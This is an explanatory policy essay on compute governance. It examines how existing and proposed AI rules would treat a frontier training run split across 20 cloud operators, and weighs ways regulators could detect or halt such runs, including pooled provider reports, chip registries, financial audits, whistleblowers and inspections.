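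Co-location is much easier to check than joint use, because an inspector can visit a building and count the accelerators, and the count will probably be the same next week. But counting by building treats unrelated customers' machines as one cluster if they share a building, and treats two halves of one training run as separate clusters if they don't. Joint use is closer to what the rule is meant to control, but it depends on software, so the same machines can be one cluster today and 20 tomorrow. An inspector needs to see traffic, code or contracts to know which.

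A bandwidth condition falls between the two, since an inspector can measure a link without knowing what it carries, but the threshold is hard to choose. Scher and colleagues picked 25 Gbps because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, but Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Because the treaty adds up the bandwidth between machines, it might still cover a run with many slow links. Read literally, it could also cover unrelated machines with fast internet connections, so a final text would need a clearer rule for adding up bandwidth.

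Because any one of the three conditions is enough, the treaty can use location to cover large sites and needs joint use only for small ones. In the 20-operator example, each site has over 300 times the permitted number of H100s, so coverage wouldn't depend on joint use. To keep each site at 16 H100s, the developer would need 6,250 sites.

### The 20-operator run under each rule

The table shows how each rule would treat the 20-operator run, with repealed and proposed rules considered as if they were in force.

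| Rule | Does the duty apply? | To whom? | Who could verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the total is 34 times the threshold | The developer, if it puts the model on the EU market | The Commission, using the developer's records; each operator could see that its own share exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, 3.4 times the threshold | The developer | The state, using the developer's records; no single operator |
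| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, 3.4 times the threshold | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | The state, using the developer's records; no single operator |
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 reporting proposal: training runs | Yes, 3.4 times the threshold | The developer, if American | The Commerce Department, using the developer's answers |
| Executive Order 14110: clusters | No, each site has 5 to 10 percent of the threshold capacity | Nobody | Each operator, for its own site |
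| 2024 reporting proposal: clusters | No, if the links between sites are slow | Nobody | Each operator, for its own site and links |
| 2024 customer-identification proposal | Identity check: yes, for a foreign developer. Report on training: depends on the trigger | Each American provider | Each provider, for its own customer but not for the total |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Yes, the run is prohibited at 340 times the limit | The governments of the countries involved | Inspectors, at each site |

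The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low enough that even one operator's records would be evidence that the developer had crossed it. The developer would need at least 35 operators, instead of 20, to keep every share below that threshold. Four operators would be enough to keep every share below the thresholds in the American laws.

### Do split runs make compute thresholds useless?

Ball argues that multi-site training, which he calls decentralized training, could undermine compute thresholds. He writes that a threshold for customer checks would give anyone who wanted to avoid them "precise instructions for how to do so." They could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations into three or four parts, or perhaps millions, and keep each below the limit. He doesn't expect the leading companies to do this and is more concerned about other actors. He also thinks nearly everyone in AI research has reasons to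 make decentralized training work, such as power shortages, spare machines at universities and, in China, American export controls.

The technical part of Ball's argument is stronger now than when he made it. He didn't know then whether developers could train across data centers belonging to different companies, or on different kinds of hardware. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since shown that different companies' machines can train a model together, though both models are far smaller than the leading ones. Google mixed two generations of its own chips in its tests of Decoupled DiLoCo.

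But the argument applies to thresholds for providers much more than to thresholds for models. A developer has to report a run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP whether it used one operator or 20, even if no operator knows about the others. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing but doesn't reduce how much they need. If anything, they need more. Training with 20 copies takes roughly 1.8 times as much computing, so a model that would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one site would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ when split, which would put it over the American threshold.

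Lower thresholds for providers would also help. If providers had to check every customer who used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, all 20 operators in the example would have to check the developer. The rule would affect few ordinary customers, because that much computing on H100s costs about $14 million at $2 per accelerator-hour. The developer could respond by using more operators, but it would then need more contracts and links and would lose some efficiency. Ball's objection that checking everyone would be a heavy burden would matter only at much lower thresholds.

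His more general criticism of compute thresholds would apply even if every run took place in one building. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Raising the threshold to exempt them also exempts models as capable as earlier large ones, because developers learn to do more with less computing. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

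Splitting a run does make it harder for a regulator to check the developer's reported total. If a run takes place at one site, the regulator can compare that total with one provider's bills. With 20 operators, it first has to find them all, and the records it has wouldn't show whether any were missing. If the developer disclosed only five of the 20, the compute on their bills would add up to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below 10²⁶ and would match the developer's report.

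## Who else could notice a split run, and what would help them?

No operator in a split run has a list of the others, but chip makers, utilities, auditors and the developer's own employees all have information about more than one site. How useful that information is depends mostly on whether it reflects the size of each site or the size of the whole run. A developer can use more sites to make each one smaller, but it still needs as many accelerators, at least as much money, and engineers who know the whole plan.

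### Pooling the providers' reports

The most direct remedy is for providers to pool what they know. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a scheme in which every provider verifies its customers' identities and reports large jobs to the other providers or to a central body. The reports cover the hardware, running time, number of operations and data traffic, and can use a customer identifier instead of a legal name.

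A program then examines the reports. It first marks a job as possible training if its total operations, its operations per second or the bandwidth between its servers exceeds a threshold. For each customer, it then adds up the jobs that ran one after another, and the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the program flags the customer for inspection.

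For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest that reporting start with jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP. In the 20-operator example, each operator's share is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so all 20 would report it. If they used the same identifier for the developer, whoever received the reports could add up the shares to get the true total of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The speed limit might catch this developer even without the sum. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that a developer who stays under it needs at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time the frontier has moved on. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that gives

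10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Each site in the example runs at about 2 × 10¹⁸, so every operator's report would trigger an inspection by itself. Reports on many companies that only run models for their users would also trigger inspections, because the first step marks any fast job as possible training. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies can afford computing on this scale.

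They also argue that disguises would help little, because a customer can add fake traffic or fake work to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. This is convincing for the number of operations but less so for the data that passes between sites, which low-communication methods do reduce. Seferis and Fist would set the traffic threshold a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of an ordinary run. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 10-second steps, an ordinary 100-day run sends about 173 petabytes from one site to another, so a threshold a thousand times lower would be 173 terabytes. DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and 4-bit numbers would exceed that, at about 430 terabytes, but the compression used for Covenant-72B would reduce the traffic to about 80 terabytes. The threshold would have to keep falling as methods improve, and more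 customers who were only copying files would then exceed it.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if sites can train with almost no communication, for example by training the blocks of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them afterwards. They doubted that low-communication training would scale, partly because the experiments they cite used models of at most about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has weakened that argument. A simpler rule would be to add up all of a customer's large training jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would sometimes flag a developer that was training separate models at different clouds, but an inspector could ask about that.

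The scheme also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) partly supports this, reporting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the suitable data centers outside China. But 5,000 H100s cost about $150 million at $30,000 each, which far more than ten companies can afford. If only the largest clouds had to report, many of the 20 operators might be exempt.

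Most of this is still only proposed. Providers already collect the data, but Seferis and Fist describe data sharing as only partly in place. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a way to share it, along with government investigations and spot checks of companies that seek large amounts of computing power.

### Counting chips instead of data centers

Scher and Thiergart would rather track accelerators than search for hidden data centers. They argue that distributed training lets many data centers act as one, and that a narrow supply chain makes the chips easier to track. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers in 2023. A registry would give each accelerator an identifier at the factory and record its owners and locations until someone destroys it.

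A registry works well against a developer that owns its machines, because it would list the 100,000 H100s in the example under one owner whether they stood in one building or 20. It works less well against a developer that rents from 20 operators, because it would list 5,000 accelerators under each operator and show no common owner. A regulator would then also need the operators' customer records.

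A registry would also have to be very accurate. If it lost track of 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimated world stock, it would be missing 157,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Small owners could be exempt. Ansari considers a registry feasible in the near term and thinks customs data could be used to trace chip shipments now.

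### Location checks and networking limits

Accelerators could also help confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 200 kilometers of fiber per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometers away by ordinary fiber. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Replies to several servers narrow the location further.

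Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could sign the messages. Scher and Thiergart say the main weakness is the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine answer in the chip's place. Even a reliable location check shows only where a chip is, not whether it is working with chips at other sites.

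A networking limit would directly restrict joint work by letting chips communicate quickly within a fixed group but only slowly with anything outside it. One proposal, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would allow less than 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second outside the group. Google needed less than that to train its 12-billion-parameter model across regions. The limit would stop conventional training between groups but probably not DiLoCo.

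Scher and Thiergart describe a much tighter version, with perhaps 128 chips per group and only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and each token takes up 4 bytes, the group needs

128 × 1,000 × 32 bits ≈ 4 megabits per second

At that rate, one compressed exchange for the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, while the sites train for only 17 minutes between exchanges. Stronger compression would narrow this gap, but a joint run would still be very slow. The limit would also interfere with legitimate work that needs more than one group, including ordinary training and some scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart think that small changes to existing technology would be enough to impose it. Ansari, however, calls limits built into the chips themselves speculative and rates limits imposed by the equipment around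 them as near-term.

### Accelerators already sold

New hardware features don't reach accelerators already in data centers. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. The accelerators that existed at the end of 2025 would be enough for more than 150 simultaneous runs like the 20-operator example.

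Replacing the chips already in use would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s alone would cost $120 billion. They say existing chips are a challenge for any registry, though they think inspectors could find out who owns many of them and where they are. Some owners could install location software on chips that have the right security hardware, but a regulator would have to require this and check that they had done so.

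Another option is to add monitoring devices around existing chips. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure power use. Both sides of an agreement could examine the devices for hidden functions before installing them. The simplest sensors could be cheap, but precise monitoring might require one for every accelerator, or millions of them. The most thorough taps would require changes to the networking hardware next to the chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that researchers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years.

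### Electricity and satellite images

Utilities know how much power each customer uses, and satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and, in infrared, waste heat. Both kinds of evidence are available today and are most useful for very large sites, such as those in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, which would each draw at least 300 megawatts.

The sites in the 20-operator example are much less conspicuous. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a site with 5,000 of them draws 7 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,600 American households by Kryś and colleagues' conversion. The whole run draws 140 megawatts, but several utilities may share that load. If the developer rents existing machines, there may be no new construction to photograph and no new grid connection. An operator's electricity bill might hardly change if another customer had been using the same accelerators.

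Power use is also weak evidence of what the machines are doing. Ansari notes that weather and molecular simulations can produce power patterns similar to those of training, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would misclassify other work as training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that satellite evidence may not be enough to verify whether a site is being used for AI.

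Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. They point out that a developer could put a data center underground or underwater, but that this would create other evidence. Few companies know how to build underwater data centers, for example, and their employees might talk.

### Following the money

An auditor who examined the developer's accounts in the example would find 20 contracts of about $24 million each. Adding more operators would create more contracts and invoices without lowering the $480 million total. If the developer had reported only five operators, its payments to the other 15 would expose the omission.

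This makes financial records one of the better ways to detect a split run, provided the auditor can trace payments made through companies with hidden owners. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as supplementary because people can forge documents, but they consider forgery harder when employees can safely report it. They also suggest checking whether a company's explanation makes sense. For example, an auditor would have reason to question an AI developer that claimed to have spent a billion dollars on weather simulations.

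Auditing is an established profession, but auditors ordinarily check whether accounts are accurate, not how much training the money paid for. A regulator would have to require that second check, and it still wouldn't cover volunteers, who contribute machines without charging for them.

### Employees who report a violation

Some of the developer's employees know about the whole run, however many sites it uses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the reports on three large models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Not all of them would know where training took place, but the engineers who kept a run going across 20 sites would, and so would some of the people who negotiated the contracts.

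Staff at the operators are less useful witnesses, because each operator may believe it is hosting a complete run. Baker and colleagues propose letting the developer's employees check some of its declarations in confidence. If a declaration listed five operators for a run that had used 20, an engineer who worked on the run would know that 15 were missing. Regular meetings with inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards would make it easier to speak up.

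Such programs need no new technology and already exist in other fields. It is unclear how well they would work here, since a company or government could share the secret with only a small group of loyal people. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would reduce the number of potential witnesses. Inspectors could interview employees, but some people lie convincingly. Governments can also use their intelligence services, which don't depend on the cooperation of the country they are investigating.

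### Inspectors

Inspectors can count accelerators, install cameras to check that nobody moves them, and compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. Ansari rates inspections as possible now, though they take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Splitting a run creates more sites to visit, but inspectors only need to find one of them. If they choose a tenth of the known data centers at random, the chance that they visit at least one of the 20 sites is

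1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

But a visit may not expose the run. If an inspector recognizes a site's share of a joint run only one time in five, the chance of discovery falls to about 33 percent. Random visits also don't help with data centers that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues warn that inspections become less reliable as training spreads over smaller clusters, but say that chip tracking and whistleblowers could still work.

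An inspector can learn more by asking the operator to account for all of its accelerators' time. Baker and colleagues propose that operators and developers declare what their machines did. The declarations would then be checked by repeating random parts of the work on trusted computers, and sensors would show whether the machines had done much more than the declared work. In the example, each site has 12 million accelerator-hours to explain. If each declaration also had to identify the run the work belonged to, the central body could add up the 20 shares, and an operator that left out its share would have a large gap in its records.

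This is a promising way to detect split runs because the inspector can look for gaps at each site without knowing about the others. But the measurements are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could go undetected within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues write that it will probably be possible to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They define large-scale computing as using thousands of accelerators over several months, and don't claim that their methods would work for much smaller jobs.

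### The dispute over detection

Transformer argued in 2025 that fears of split runs escaping detection were exaggerated. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of AI computing, told the publication that only around a dozen companies owned enough data center capacity for frontier training, even when each company's sites were counted together. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases, and an information-sharing program could cover developers that rent from several of them. Sites for frontier training would still be too large to hide, and laying fiber between them would require conspicuous construction.

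Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because they think low-communication methods are making runs harder to detect and that developers could vary the timing of exchanges to hide the pattern. But they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant, since a split run needs at least as much computing as a run at one site.

The two sides are partly describing different runs. Transformer is right about a 10-gigawatt run, which would need enormous sites and fiber links. The argument about construction mostly fails for the 20-operator example, which still exceeds the American thresholds, because the developer can rent existing machines and use ordinary connections. The argument about ownership is stronger, but it depends on an information-sharing program that Transformer says governments could create.

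Transformer also expects detection to become easier because future models will need about ten times as much computing. This is true of the largest runs, but a run just above a fixed threshold will take up a smaller share of the world's accelerators every year, and more companies will be able to host part of it. Transformer acknowledges that reinforcement learning could weaken its case, because this kind of training needs less communication and could make both large sites and new fiber unnecessary.

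Ansari cites Mueller's more radical objection that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control over all such systems. That would be a serious problem for a rule covering every gaming computer, but a rule for customers with thousands of data center accelerators needs far less control. Ansari also warns that frontier training could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, evaluates how feasible it is to evade rules through distributed training and recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

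### What monitoring would cost

Pooled reports would contain information that companies normally hide from competitors. A cloud company could learn how much a rival's largest customer was renting, and a sudden increase might reveal that the customer was about to train a new model. Replacing names with identifiers offers little protection when only a few companies place orders that large. Sending reports to a central body that doesn't pass them on would be safer than sharing them directly between providers, but that body would be an attractive target for spies.

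Monitoring also affects privacy. Ansari notes that European data protection law can complicate sending customer records to the United States, and cites concerns about civil liberties and about governments using chip registries to suppress research. Baker and colleagues want to limit monitoring to large-scale computing and use hardware that reveals only whether a customer complied. That hardware would be most useful for checking a developer's code and data. Adding up accelerator-hours requires much less sensitive information, so a regulator could start by doing that.

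The main problem for small operators is the fixed cost of compliance. A host with one server of eight H100s earns at most about $140,000 a year at $2 per accelerator-hour, and a single compliance officer could cost that much. At the same rate, an operator with 5,000 accelerators could earn nearly $88 million a year and should be able to afford identity checks and regular reports. It therefore makes sense to exempt very small hosts, though a marketplace that rents out their machines could report on their behalf.

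Cooperation between governments is probably the hardest part. A developer could choose operators in countries that don't share reports, and Seferis and Fist call coordination between jurisdictions the main obstacle to their scheme. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help by concentrating accelerators in fewer countries. But countries that import chips may object to a system run mainly by exporters, especially if it includes a way to switch the chips off.

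### Noticing a run and stopping it

Baker and colleagues treat detecting a violation and acting on it as separate problems. A provider that hosts an entire run can stop it by suspending the customer's account, as cloud companies already do for other violations. In a split run, each operator can suspend only its own part.

With methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites can continue training when one drops out. If one of the 20 operators withdrew halfway through the 100-day run, the other 19 would need 52.6 days instead of 50 to finish. If ten withdrew at that point, the run would finish about 50 days late. Conventional synchronous training would stop when a site dropped out, but the developer could restart it from a saved copy. Shutting down a site doesn't delete the copies of the model stored elsewhere.

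A regulator would do better to target the coordinator. In the example, that is a single developer with a contract at every site, so a court could order it to stop. If the developer were abroad or ignored the order, the regulator would need to reach most of the operators or disable whatever combined their updates. Monthly reporting by providers could also delay action, since a 100-day run could be almost a third complete before anyone added up the shares.

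The evidence might also be ambiguous at first. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions and closer inspections, then moving to temporary pauses or partial penalties if the answers are unsatisfactory. This is reasonable for a company that cooperates, but it gives an uncooperative company more time to finish training.

Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about networks with no coordinator at all. If participants themselves admitted new machines, checked one another's work and combined updates, there would be no obvious organization to order to stop. No known run is that decentralized. Covenant AI could have shut down the validator for Covenant-72B, and Pluralis could have stopped admitting machines and saving the state of its run.

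Off-switches built into chips could in theory stop even a fully decentralized run. In one design that Ansari describes, an accelerator falls to 1 percent of its normal speed when its license expires. A government could refuse to renew the licenses without having to find the machines. But existing accelerators don't have this feature, and whoever issued the licenses could disable other countries' computers. Some proposals would require several governments to agree first, which would limit abuse but make a quick shutdown harder.

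### The case for decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues write that supporters of decentralized training want collectively owned, open models that could compete with those of the largest companies. They estimate that startups in the field had raised about $145 million by 2025. Some supporters believe that wider access would protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI providers.

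Another possible benefit is access to private data. Owners of conversations, vehicle data or camera recordings may be unwilling to send them to an AI company, but might train a copy of a model on their own machines and share only the updates. Such models could suit local needs better, and countries could cooperate without moving data across borders. A known coordinator could run the same kind of training, so these benefits don't require a network that nobody can stop. Updates can reveal something about the underlying data, so participants would still need privacy protections.

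Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall, but they suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse keep up. A reporting threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would exclude every documented open run so far, including Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³. Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter treaty that would require approval even for a run as small as Pluralis-8B.
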